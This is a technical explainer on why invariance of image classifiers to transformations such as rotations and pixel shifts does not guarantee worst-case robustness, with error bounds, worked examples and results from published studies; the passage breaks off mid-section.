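# Invariance and robustness to a range of transformations: why one does not guarantee the other

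## The terms: transformations, embeddings, invariance and worst-case error

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "ship". A slight tilt of the camera should not change its answer. A classifier is *invariant* to a range of transformations, such as all rotations up to 30°, if none of them changes its output. It is *robust* to the range if, for nearly every picture, it answers correctly under every transformation in the range. Developers usually pursue both properties through data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the examples. This makes the model's answers change less often, but a model whose answers seldom change can still, for many pictures, be wrong under at least one transformation. How much robustness invariance implies depends on what exactly stays the same, and on whether one counts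 failures under a typical transformation or under the worst one. The question also arises for text, where the transformation may be a rewording, but most of the early research concerned images.

### From input to predicted class

A neural network computes its answer in stages. The input $x$, which for an image is the list of its pixel values, passes through a series of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new vector. The vector at a given layer is the *embedding* of the input at that layer, $e(x)$. The last layer yields one score per class. These scores are the *logits* $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and they are themselves an embedding, the final one. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities $p_k(x)$, and the predicted class $\hat y(x)$ is the one with the highest score:

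$$x \to e(x) \to f(x) \to p(x) \to \hat y(x), \qquad p_k(x)=\frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\sum_j \exp f_j(x)}, \qquad \hat y(x)=\arg\max_k f_k(x).$$

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and ship are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier answers "cat". The *margin* is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. If the picture shows a cat, the margin is 2 − 1 = 1. The margin is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong.

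Information can be lost at each step. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, and many different sets of probabilities make "cat" the most probable class. Two inputs can therefore have the same predicted class but quite different embeddings, although inputs with the same embedding also have the same logits, probabilities and predicted class.

### A limited range and a full group

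Let $a$ stand for one transformation, such as a rotation by 15°, and $a(x)$ for the input $x$ after that transformation. The *transformation set* or range, $\mathcal A$, contains all the transformations that the model should withstand. In *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (2022), Wang, Huang and colleagues test with rotations of 0°, 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues allow any rotation up to 30° together with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's size, or 3 pixels for an image 32 pixels wide.

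Mathematical work on the subject often assumes that the transformations form a *group*. A group contains the identity (which leaves the input unchanged), an inverse for every member, and the combination of any two members. All rotations through the full circle form a group, but rotations of up to 30° do not, because two 30° turns make a 60° turn, which is outside the range. Engstrom and colleagues encounter this with one of their own defences, which rotates each incoming image by several random angles of up to 15° and takes a majority vote. If an attacker has already turned the image by 30°, the classifier may have to classify it at 45°.

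With the full group of rotations, a picture and a copy turned by 90° can be rotated into exactly the same set of pictures, whereas a limited range of angles gives each copy a different set. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, define a transformation set as a collection of images that are small rotations of one another, and note that nobody can tell whether a given test image is in the middle of its collection or at the edge. In practice, they search a range of angles around whatever image they have.

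Researchers accept a limited range of transformations, though it is less tidy than the full set, because larger transformations can change the correct label. Simard, Le Cun and Denker pointed out in the early 1990s, in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, that invariance to every rotation is undesirable for handwritten digits, because half a turn makes a "6" into a "9".

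### Data augmentation and its objective

Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the average loss $L$, a penalty for poor answers, over $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$. Random augmentation adds one step. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, write out the procedure: pick a small batch of examples, draw a random transformation for each, compute the gradient of the loss on the transformed copies, and update the parameters. The label stays as it was. Over many updates this amounts to minimising

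$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb E_{a\sim Q}\big[L(\theta;\,a(x_i),\,y_i)\big],$$

where $Q$ is the distribution from which the transformations come, often the uniform one over the range. Chen and colleagues work with groups, but the formula makes equal sense for a limited range.

The expectation in this formula averages over transformations, so it can be low even when the loss on one transformation is high. Take one image, ten rotations and the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability for the correct class. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on nine rotations and 2 on the tenth, while model B has 0.3 on all ten. Their averages are 0.29 and 0.30, so A is slightly better under this objective. But a loss of 2 means a probability of only 0.14 for the correct class, which usually goes with a wrong answer, while a loss of 0.3 means a probability of 0.74, so B is right on every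 rotation. Training for the worst case replaces the expectation with a maximum over $a \in \mathcal A$, and under that objective B is much better, with a loss of 0.3 against 2 for A.

### Clean, average and worst-case error

The same choice between average and maximum appears when one tests a model. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set the options side by side, mainly for small additive changes to the pixels. For transformations in general, they give three error rates. *Clean error* is the share of untransformed test inputs that the model gets wrong:

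$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{clean}}=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\hat y(x)\neq y\big].$$

*Average error* is the error rate when each test input gets a randomly drawn transformation:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{avg}}=\Pr_{(x,y),\,a\sim Q}\big[\hat y(a(x))\neq y\big].$$

*Worst-case error* is the share of test inputs that at least one transformation in the set makes the model get wrong:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{worst}}=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\text{there is an } a\in\mathcal A \text{ with } \hat y(a(x))\neq y\big].$$

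A single failure anywhere in the range is enough for an image to count in full. Robustness means that this last number is low.

*Prediction invariance* leaves the correct label out altogether. An input has it if its predicted class is the same under every transformation in the set, whether or not that class is right. Over a test set one can report the share of such inputs:

$$\mathrm{Inv}_{\text{pred}}=\Pr_{x}\big[\hat y(a(x))=\hat y(a'(x)) \text{ for all } a,a'\in\mathcal A\big].$$

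An invented example with four images and five rotations shows how much these numbers can differ. Each cell where the classifier is wrong shows the classifier's answer.

| Image | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | right | right | right | right | right |
| Dog | right | right | right | right | wrong (cat) |
| Ship | right | right | wrong (truck) | right | right |
| Truck | wrong (ship) | wrong (ship) | wrong (ship) | wrong (ship) | wrong (ship) |

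Clean error is 25%, because one of the four images in the 0° column is misclassified. Average error, with all five rotations equally likely, is 35%, because seven of the twenty cells are wrong. Worst-case error is 75%, because three of the four rows contain at least one wrong cell. Prediction invariance holds for 50% of the images, since the predicted class is constant for the cat and the truck, although the truck is misclassified at every rotation.

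Worst-case error is never lower than average error and, because the set includes the 0° rotation, never lower than clean error either. It is also a strict measure, since an image misclassified at one angle counts as much as an image misclassified at all five. Robey and colleagues propose an intermediate measure, which counts an image as an error only if the model misclassifies it under more than a share $\rho$ of the transformations. With $\rho$ at 20%, the dog and the ship no longer count as errors, because each is misclassified at only one rotation in five, and the error rate drops from 75% to 25%.

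Nobody can check every angle in a continuous range, so Engstrom and colleagues use two substitutes. The first is a grid that combines 31 rotations with five horizontal and five vertical shifts, giving 775 versions of every image. The second, *worst-of-k*, needs less computation. It draws $k$ random transformations and keeps the one on which the model does worst. Either method can miss a failure, but any failure it finds is real, so the measured worst-case error is a lower bound on the true one.

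The rate of changed predictions can also be measured per copy or per image. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) reports a per-copy rate, the probability that a one-pixel change to an image alters the network's top answer. This probability approaches 30% under some of the paper's protocols. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Its flip rate is the share of altered copies whose answer differs from the answer for the original, and its image vulnerability is the share of images with at least one such copy. In the table above, two of the sixteen rotated copies flip (12.5%), and two of the four images have a copy that flips (50%). For a two-billion-parameter model, Wani and colleagues found a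 flip rate of 7.9% and an image vulnerability of 37.6% across shifts, crops, rescalings, rotations and text overlays combined.

Whether average or worst-case error matters more depends on how the transformations are chosen. If each image is rotated once at random, average error measures how often the model can be expected to fail. An adversary can keep trying rotations until one causes a mistake, and will succeed on every image that counts towards worst-case error. Engstrom and colleagues stress that such an attack needs only the model's answers to a number of queries, not access to its internals. A deployed system can face the same problem without an adversary, because it sees the same object many times. For a car's vision system, classifying a pedestrian correctly in most frames may not be enough. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) grouped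 57,897 video images into 3,139 sets that human reviewers judged similar, and found that natural variation within the sets reduced classifiers' accuracy by a median of 16 percentage points on one dataset and 10 on the other.

### Invariance of the embedding

*Embedding invariance* makes a demand further up the chain: an input and its transformed copies should have the same, or nearly the same, embedding. For a small tolerance $\varepsilon$,

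$$\|e(a(x))-e(x)\|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for all } a\in\mathcal A,$$

and $\varepsilon=0$ is the exact case. Researchers seldom report this for every input and every transformation. They report summaries, and two of these are easy to confuse. The *paired distance* compares each input with its own copy and averages over the $n$ inputs. The *distributional distance* compares the whole cloud of original embeddings with the whole cloud of transformed ones and ignores which belongs to which. A common choice for it is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance one can get by matching the points of one cloud to those of the other in any way $\pi$ one likes:

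$$D_{\text{pair}}=\frac1n\sum_i\|e(x_i)-e(a(x_i))\|, \qquad W_1=\min_{\pi}\frac1n\sum_i\|e(x_i)-e(a(x_{\pi(i)}))\|.$$

Matching each input with its own transformed copy is one of the matchings that $W_1$ minimizes over, so $W_1$ is never larger than the paired distance, but it can be much smaller. If two images have embeddings 0 and 1 and a rotation swaps these embeddings, the paired distance is 1 and the distributional distance is 0. Wang and colleagues define a model's invariance using the largest value of a distributional distance over all pairs of transformations in the set.

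That constant predictions do not require a constant embedding has a short proof, which Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives in general form. Split the classifier into a map $h$ from input to embedding and a head $c$ from embedding to output, so that the output is $c(h(x))$. Now append some further quantity $q(x)$ to the embedding, for instance the angle at which the picture is tilted, and let the new head ignore it:

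$$h^q(x)=(h(x),\,q(x)), \qquad c^q(u,v)=c(u).$$

Every output and error rate stays the same, but the new embedding changes with each rotation, even if the old one did not. Invariance of the output and invariance of the embedding coincide when the head is injective, meaning that different embeddings always give different outputs. A head that outputs a class label is rarely injective, since thousands of embeddings have to share ten labels. Wani and colleagues found that in practice, answers often stayed the same while the embeddings changed substantially.

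### Early work

In 1991, when training on distorted copies was already an established technique, *Tangent Prop*, by Simard, Victorri and colleagues, proposed teaching invariance directly. It added a penalty on the derivative of the network's output with respect to a transformation parameter, such as the angle of rotation, taken at the undistorted image, so that training pushed this derivative towards zero. On a small artificial task, this method converged after 1,300 passes through the data, against 8,000 for training on distorted copies, but a zero derivative ensures invariance only close to each training image. Systematic tests of the worst case came much later. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searched for the smallest transformation that changes a classifier's answer on a given image, and averaged its size over many images. Two classifiers of handwritten digits with nearly equal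 test errors, 0.7% and 0.8%, scored 1.7 and 2.1 for shifts (higher is more invariant), so similar accuracy did not mean similar invariance. Engstrom and colleagues credit this work with the first observation that small rotations and shifts can fool neural networks on two standard image datasets. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters, so *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaced it with ManiFool, which moves step by step towards the point where the answer changes while staying among transformed versions of the image. That made the test feasible for large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Testing the same networks with random transformations gave a somewhat different ranking. Both methods look for a change in the predicted class, whether or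 not the prediction was correct, so a classifier that gave the same wrong answer at every angle would be rated highly invariant.

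## What invariance implies about worst-case error, and what it does not

If a classifier gives the same answer for every rotation of an image, its worst-case error over rotations equals its error on untransformed images. Invariance prevents transformations from adding errors, but it doesn't correct the errors the classifier already makes. The proof assumes that the transformation set $\mathcal A$ contains the identity and that the correct label $y$ of an image stays the same under every transformation in the set.

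### From constant predictions to worst-case error

Take an input $x$ whose predicted class is the same for all $a\in\mathcal A$. If $\hat y(x)=y$, the classifier is right on every transformed copy, and $x$ counts towards neither clean nor worst-case error. If $\hat y(x)\neq y$, it counts towards both. When this holds for every input, the two error rates are equal:

$$\mathrm{Inv}_{\text{pred}}=1\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{Err}_{\text{worst}}=\mathrm{Err}_{\text{clean}}.$$

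Exact embedding invariance gives the same result, since equal embeddings lead to equal predictions.

Most classifiers are constant on some inputs and not on others. Suppose $x$ counts towards worst-case error, so that $\hat y(a(x))\neq y$ for some $a$. Either the classifier was already wrong on $x$ itself, or it was right on $x$ and wrong on $a(x)$, in which case its prediction changed. Every worst-case error therefore falls under at least one of two headings, and

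$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{worst}}\;\le\;\mathrm{Err}_{\text{clean}}+\Pr_x\big[\hat y(a(x))\neq\hat y(x)\text{ for some }a\in\mathcal A\big]=\mathrm{Err}_{\text{clean}}+(1-\mathrm{Inv}_{\text{pred}}).$$

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, use this bound for small additive changes to the pixels. They point out that the second term contains no labels, so unlabelled images are enough to estimate it and train to reduce it. It is often the larger term. They cite a network trained against worst-case pixel changes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its clean error was 13% and its worst-case error was 54%, with the additional 41 points coming from predictions that changed.

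The bound can count an image twice, because an image that the classifier gets wrong at 0° and right at 15° appears in both terms. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, avoid this with an exact identity. Translated from pixel changes to a general transformation set, it reads

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{worst}}=\mathrm{Err}_{\text{clean}}+\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\hat y(x)=y\text{, but }\hat y(a(x))\neq y\text{ for some }a\in\mathcal A\big].$$

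They call the last term the boundary error. It covers inputs that the classifier gets right but that a transformation can move across the *decision boundary*, the surface where the predicted class changes.

There is also a bound from below. If an image receives two different answers within the set, at least one of them is wrong, because the image has only one correct label. So every image with a changing prediction counts towards worst-case error, and

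$$\max\big(\mathrm{Err}_{\text{clean}},\,1-\mathrm{Inv}_{\text{pred}}\big)\;\le\;\mathrm{Err}_{\text{worst}}\;\le\;\mathrm{Err}_{\text{clean}}+(1-\mathrm{Inv}_{\text{pred}}).$$

Robustness thus implies invariant predictions on nearly all inputs. For example, a model with a worst-case error of 5% must predict the same class under every transformation for at least 95% of inputs. Invariance implies robustness only if clean error is also low. In the earlier table of four images, the clean error was 25% and the prediction changed on 50% of the images. Worst-case error reached its upper limit, the sum of the two, because the classifier was right at 0° on both images whose predictions changed.

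### Measured cases

The second term must count an image if its prediction changes *anywhere* in the set. Published "consistency" figures usually come from one random transformation per image, so using them can make the bound too low. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) reports the figures needed to check this for XCiT-Nano, a small transformer-based image classifier, under cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave the frame on one side re-enter on the other. Clean error on ImageNet was 29.6%, and a random whole-pixel shift changed the prediction on 16.3% of images. These sum to 45.9%, but worst-case error over all 169 shifts of up to six pixels in each direction was 49.1%. The bound still holds, and it implies that at least 19.5% of images (49.1 minus 29.6) changed class somewhere on the grid, compared with the 16.3% that changed under a single random shift.

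Worst-case accuracy can also equal clean accuracy in practice. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, built a network whose output provably stays the same under any cyclic shift, including shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 81.04%, and its worst-case accuracy was the same on three different grids of shifts, one of them with nearly 4,000 half-pixel positions. The ordinary network they started from had a higher clean accuracy, 82.12%, but its worst-case accuracy on the half-pixel grid was only 73.65%.

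### Four inferences that fail

A very small classifier can show where inferring either invariance or robustness from the other goes wrong. The embedding is a single number, and the classifier outputs "cat" when it is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The test set has one cat and one dog, and the transformations are rotations by 0°, 15° and 30°. Each row of the table describes a different model.

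| Model | Cat's embedding at 0°, 15°, 30° | Dog's embedding at 0°, 15°, 30° | Largest move | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "cat" | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Wide class regions | 1, 5, 9 | −1, −5, −9 | 8 | 0% |
| Close to the boundary | 0.01, 0.01, −0.01 | −0.01, −0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 100% |
| Fails at the middle angle | 2, −2, 2 | −2, 2, −2 | 4 | 100% |

An invariant model can still have high worst-case error. A model that always answers "cat" is as invariant as a model can be, in its embeddings as well as its predictions, but it misclassifies every dog. Real networks can come close to this. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020)ّdescribes networks trained on CIFAR-10 whose output does not change under whole-pixel cyclic shifts. When the test images were flipped upside down, the networks still gave the same answer for every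 shift of an image, but accuracy dropped from about 94% to between 45% and 48%. Monitoring consistency alone would not have revealed this drop. Because the predictions were constant across shifts, worst-case error over the shifts equalled clean error, which was above 50% on the flipped images.

**Robustness does not guarantee invariant embeddings.** In the second row, the embeddings move a long way, but the cat's stay positive and the dog's stay negative, so every answer is right. Wang and colleagues found a similar case using handwritten digits with varying amounts of fine detail removed. One of their networks classified 98.8% of the digits correctly in all five versions, yet its invariance score was only 35 out of 100. The score is the percentage of an image's five nearest neighbours, among all versions of all images in its class, that are versions of the image itself. An image always counts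 as one of its own neighbours, so the score usually cannot fall below 20.

**Small embedding shifts do not guarantee robustness.** The third model's embeddings shift by no more than 0.02, but it still gets both images wrong at 30° because both lie right next to the boundary. The distributional distance between 0° and 30° is zero, as in the earlier example of swapped embeddings. Multiplying every number in that model's row by 1,000 would leave its predictions the same but increase the largest shift to 20. An embedding distance can therefore limit worst-case error only in relation to the margin.

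A perfect score on Wang and colleagues' test does not rule out such failures. On CIFAR-10 images, again with fine detail removed, one of their networks scored 100, meaning that the versions of each image were one another's nearest neighbours. Its clean accuracy was 82.0% and its worst-case accuracy 79.4%. By Zhang and colleagues' identity, the 2.6-point difference is the share of images that the network classified correctly before transformation but that had at least one version across the decision boundary. The other 18 points of worst-case error come from images that the network misclassified before any transformation.

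**Invariance on the tested transformations does not imply invariance on the whole range.** The fourth model produces identical embeddings and no errors at 0° and 30°, but at 15° it is wrong about both images. Michaeli and colleagues found a milder version of this when they tested a network built with Chaman and Dokmanić's method. Its accuracy was 82.11% on unshifted images and the same in the worst case over whole-pixel shifts. Worst-case accuracy fell to 79.68% over half-pixel shifts and to 76.31% over a grid of other fractions. On that last grid, the ordinary network, which had no guarantee, scored higher, at 77.82%. Michaeli and Soudry saw the same pattern in a transformer, with 81.3% for whole-pixel shifts and 78.2% for half-pixel ones. This matters in practice because a moving camera rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels.

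Even the network with a guarantee for fractional shifts has that guarantee only when the shifts are cyclic. When a real camera moves, new scenery enters the frame at one edge and old scenery disappears at the other. *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested this network and others under realistic shifts and found all of them far from robust, even to a shift of one pixel. Michaeli and colleagues had already explained that no guarantee can cover such shifts in general, because the object may leave the picture. Their network still held up better than its competitors when they moved the crop window across a larger photograph.

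The choice of test images matters in the same way as the choice of transformations. Michaeli and colleagues repeated the fractional-shift test on artificially corrupted photographs. The network with guaranteed invariance again lost no accuracy to the shifts. The other networks, which had only learned their invariance from data, lost more accuracy to the shifts as the corruption got worse.

### When minimising worst-case loss leads to invariance

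These counterexamples do not rule out that a good robust model is invariant. Yang and colleagues asked which functions minimise the worst-case loss, and proved two theorems about them.

Their transformation sets, which consist of images, do not overlap: every image $x$ belongs to exactly one, $G^x$. A function $f$ from images to logits is invariant if it is constant on each set. The two losses, for a random image $X$ with label $Y$, are

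$$L_{\text{clean}}(f)=\mathbb E\,\ell(f(X),Y),\qquad L_{\text{worst}}(f)=\mathbb E\sup_{x'\in G^X}\ell(f(x'),Y).$$

The expectations run over the true distribution of images and labels, not over a training set.

*Theorem 1.* Suppose the class of functions available to training contains every invariant function. Then every minimiser of $L_{\text{worst}}$ is invariant, and the invariant function with the lowest clean loss also minimises $L_{\text{worst}}$ over the whole class.

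The proof replaces a varying output with a constant one. Suppose $f$ takes several values on one transformation set. For each possible label, the worst-case loss is the highest loss among these values. Averaged over labels, it is at least as high as the average loss of any single value, and therefore of the best constant output. Replacing the varying output with that constant thus cannot raise the worst-case loss. Doing this on every set yields an invariant function, which the class contains by assumption. The second half of the theorem restates the equality from the beginning of this section in terms of losses. An invariant function has the same loss on every version of an image, so its clean and worst-case losses are equal.

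A numerical example helps here. Suppose an unclear picture has two equally common versions, and that people label either version "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20% of the time. A model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one version and 0.7 on the other. If the label is "cat", the worse version is the one with 0.7, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.36. If the label is "dog", the worse version is the one with 0.9, and the loss is 2.30. The expected worst-case loss is

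$$0.8\times0.36+0.2\times2.30\approx0.75.$$

A model that gives 0.8 on both versions has a worst-case loss of 0.50. Even a constant output of 0.7 (loss 0.53) or 0.9 (loss 0.54) is better than switching between 0.7 and 0.9, because a varying output lets the adversary choose a different version for each label.

By Theorem 1, the functions with the lowest worst-case error are among the invariant ones. An invariant function can still have high worst-case error, as the classifier that always answers "cat" does.

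*Theorem 2.* Suppose in addition that, given the transformation set, the label does not depend on which version of the picture is seen. Then a minimiser of the worst-case loss also minimises the clean loss, so robustness does not require worse clean performance. If every version in each set also occurs in the data, and the loss satisfies a technical condition, then every minimiser of the clean loss is invariant too.

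The unclear picture satisfies the added assumption, since both versions have the same 80:20 split, and predicting "cat" with probability 0.8 on both minimizes either loss. If the split for the second version is instead 40% "cat" and 60% "dog", the lowest average clean loss is 0.59, reached by predicting 0.8 on the first version and 0.4 on the second. An invariant model must assign both versions the same probability. The best choice is 0.6, which gives a higher clean loss of 0.67, so the trade-off returns.

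The last part of Theorem 2 concerns ordinary training. If pictures already occur at every tilt in the range, minimising clean loss should produce invariance, given unlimited data. Robust training may also improve clean accuracy on such data, as it did in Yang and colleagues' experiments with photographs of house numbers.

### Which premises hold for a trained network

**A unique best output.** The step from "a constant is no worse" to "every minimiser is constant" works only if each set has a single best constant output. With cross-entropy, the best probabilities are unique but the best logits are not, because different logits can give the same probabilities. A minimiser could therefore switch between such logits as the picture turns. The theorem guarantees constant probabilities but does not constrain embeddings at earlier layers. If the loss is the error rate, even the probabilities may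 vary, because every output that ranks the right class first is equally good. This is how the model with wide class regions can have a worst-case error of zero even though its embeddings move by 8.

Small pixel changes do not satisfy the premise that transformation sets are disjoint, because the neighbourhoods of nearby points overlap. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are points on a line, divided into segments of length $\epsilon$ whose labels alternate between negative and positive, and an adversary may move any point by up to $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the labels perfectly has a clean error of zero, but its worst-case error is 100% because every point is within reach of a segment with the opposite label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a clean error and a worst-case error of 50%. Yang and colleagues explain that such examples do not contradict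 their second theorem because the neighbourhoods overlap.

Rotations fit the premise better, but only in theory. A training program cannot determine where in its set an image lies, so to be sure of covering a 30° set it has to search 60°, 30° in each direction. The ranges for an image and its rotated copy then overlap, and the program minimises an upper limit on the theorem's worst-case loss instead of the loss itself. The theorems also assume that each pixel image corresponds to exactly one continuous picture, which can be rotated and rotated back without loss. Actual programs lose some of the original because they estimate the new pixel values by interpolation and fill the empty corners with black.

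**Unlimited data.** No training set meets this premise, and without it the conclusion about clean loss can reverse. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) construct a case in which a perfect predictor exists and the augmented example is correctly labeled, yet adding it makes the model worse on ordinary inputs. In a numerical version of their construction, a linear model predicts $y$ as a weighted sum of three input coordinates, and the true weights are $(1,0,1)$. The only training example is $(0,0,1)$, with label 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and training picks the smallest, $(0,0,1)$. When the transformed copy $(1,1,0)$ is added, whose correct label is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1)$.

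The first weight has moved closer to its true value of 1, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0. If the first coordinate of ordinary inputs has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10 (both with mean zero and uncorrelated), the expected squared error is

$$1\times1^2+10\times0^2=1\ \text{ before},\qquad 1\times0.5^2+10\times0.5^2=2.75\ \text{ after}.$$

The single copy fixed only the sum of the first two weights, and the preference for small weights divided that sum wrongly. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the harm disappears once the examples and their copies cover all directions of the input space. Consistent with this result, they found on CIFAR-10 that training against worst-case pixel changes raised clean error, but the gap to ordinary training narrowed as the training set grew.

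The assumption that the model class includes all the invariant functions is a tolerable idealisation for large neural networks, which can represent a great many functions, though it is not literally true of a network of fixed size. The assumption of exact minimisation is harder to defend. When each picture has one certain label, cross-entropy approaches its minimum of zero only as the logits grow without limit, so no network with finite logits reaches it. The loss also has many local minima, and training stops wherever it is when the schedule ends. Yang and colleagues concede that worst-case training may end far from the true minimum, so they add an explicit penalty on changes in the output instead of relying on worst-case training alone to produce invariance.

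## Transformations that change the correct answer

Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, so a classifier that gives the same answer at every angle must get one of the two wrong. Invariance prevents a transformation from adding errors only if the transformation preserves the correct label.

The usual measure of worst-case error hides the problem. It compares every answer with the label of the original image, so a model that answers "6" at every angle gets full marks. Let $o(x)$ be the label that a careful person would give to $x$. A measure that follows the label as it changes is

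$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{true}}=\Pr_x\big[\text{there is an }a\in\mathcal A\text{ with }\hat y(a(x))\neq o(a(x))\big],$$

leaving out transformed images that nobody could label. Any image with a constant prediction and a changing label counts towards this error.

If the rotated versions also occur in the data, even clean error suffers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove a lower bound for classifiers that are invariant to a group. The group sorts images into *orbits*, sets whose members it can turn into one another. An invariant classifier has one answer per orbit, so it can do no better than choose the most common label in each:

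$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{clean}}\;\ge\;\sum_{\text{orbits }O}\;\min_k\;\Pr\big[x\in O,\;o(x)\neq k\big].$$

Suppose 100 test images include thirty 6s and twenty 9s, and each 9 is a different one of the 6s turned upside down. A classifier that is invariant to half turns gives both images in each pair the same label, so it makes at least 20 mistakes. The 0s and 4s do not add to this minimum, because a 0 keeps its label when turned and an upside-down 4 does not occur in the data. However, Wang, Zhu and colleagues show that invariance in cases like the 4 can still do harm.

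### Different images with identical logits

A network can become invariant to a change of content without being trained to. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an invertible network, which turns an image into a vector of the same length and can be run backwards to recover the image. Some entries of the vector serve as the logits, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the logits of one image with the ignored entries of another and ran the network backwards on the result.

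The resulting pictures looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first. On ImageNet, all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same while the visible object changed. The network was about as accurate as ResNet-18, a standard network, with an error rate of 29.5% against 30.4%. A gradient-based search produced similar pictures for ResNet-152, which is not invertible, though the logits matched only approximately.

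Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss. Once part of the evidence in an image is enough to predict the training labels, the loss offers no incentive to use the rest. If $z_s$ stands for the logits and $z_n$ for the ignored entries, the information that an image contains about its label splits into

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s),$$

and ordinary training works only on the first term. Their alternative loss adds a second classifier that tries to read the label from $z_n$, and trains the network to make it fail, which pushes the information about the class into the logits.

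These pictures replace the whole content of an image, a change that no developer would require a model to withstand. If only the predicted class has to stay the same, allowing unlimited changes also makes such examples trivial to find, since any digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8 counts as a "changed" 8. It is more worrying when the correct label changes *within* the range of transformations that the model was trained or certified to withstand. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reported such cases, and a larger study followed a year later.

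### Changing a digit within the permitted limits

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies small pixel changes to images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One common limit, $\ell_\infty\le\varepsilon$, lets every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$ on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Another, $\ell_0$, restricts how many pixels change. Robust training assumes that no change within the limit changes which digit the image shows.

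To test this, the researchers took a digit, say an 8, and searched the training images of other classes for the one closest to it in pixels. Before comparing, they could rotate each candidate by up to 20°, shift it, shear it or resize it. For the $\ell_0$ version, they grouped the pixels that differed into clusters, tried copying only some of the clusters onto the 8, and used a generative model to pick the most convincing result. For the $\ell_\infty$ version, they moved each pixel of the 8 as close to the matching pixel in the chosen image as $\varepsilon$ allowed. They didn't use the classifier under attack in either version.

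Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with untouched ones. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. All labellers agreed on 98 of 100 untouched digits. The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded and how often two models agreed with people about the digits whose label had changed. Binary-ABS is a published model designed for robustness.

| Permitted change | Attacks that changed the human label | Ordinary network agrees with people | Binary-ABS agrees with people |
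|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels ($\ell_0$, about 26 on average) | 55% | 80% | 47% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8% |

Binary-ABS had a robust accuracy of 60% at $\varepsilon=0.4$ by the usual measure. The ordinary network also got many of the altered digits wrong, and the models' percentages in each row are based on a few dozen images at most. But every robust model in the comparison did worse than the ordinary one. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against increasingly large pixel changes, the networks agreed with people less as the training limit rose.

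The same happened to a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel alters its correct prediction. On the 100 automated examples at that limit, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time and the labels people gave the altered images 63% of the time. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and on these the network agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, even when the altered digit should get a different label.

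### Why adjusting the limit does not help

The formal argument covers any distance used to decide which changes to an image are small. A distance is *aligned* with the correct labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Ordinary pixel distances are not aligned, because shifting a digit sideways changes many pixels without changing its label, while changing a few well-chosen pixels can turn a 3 into a 5.

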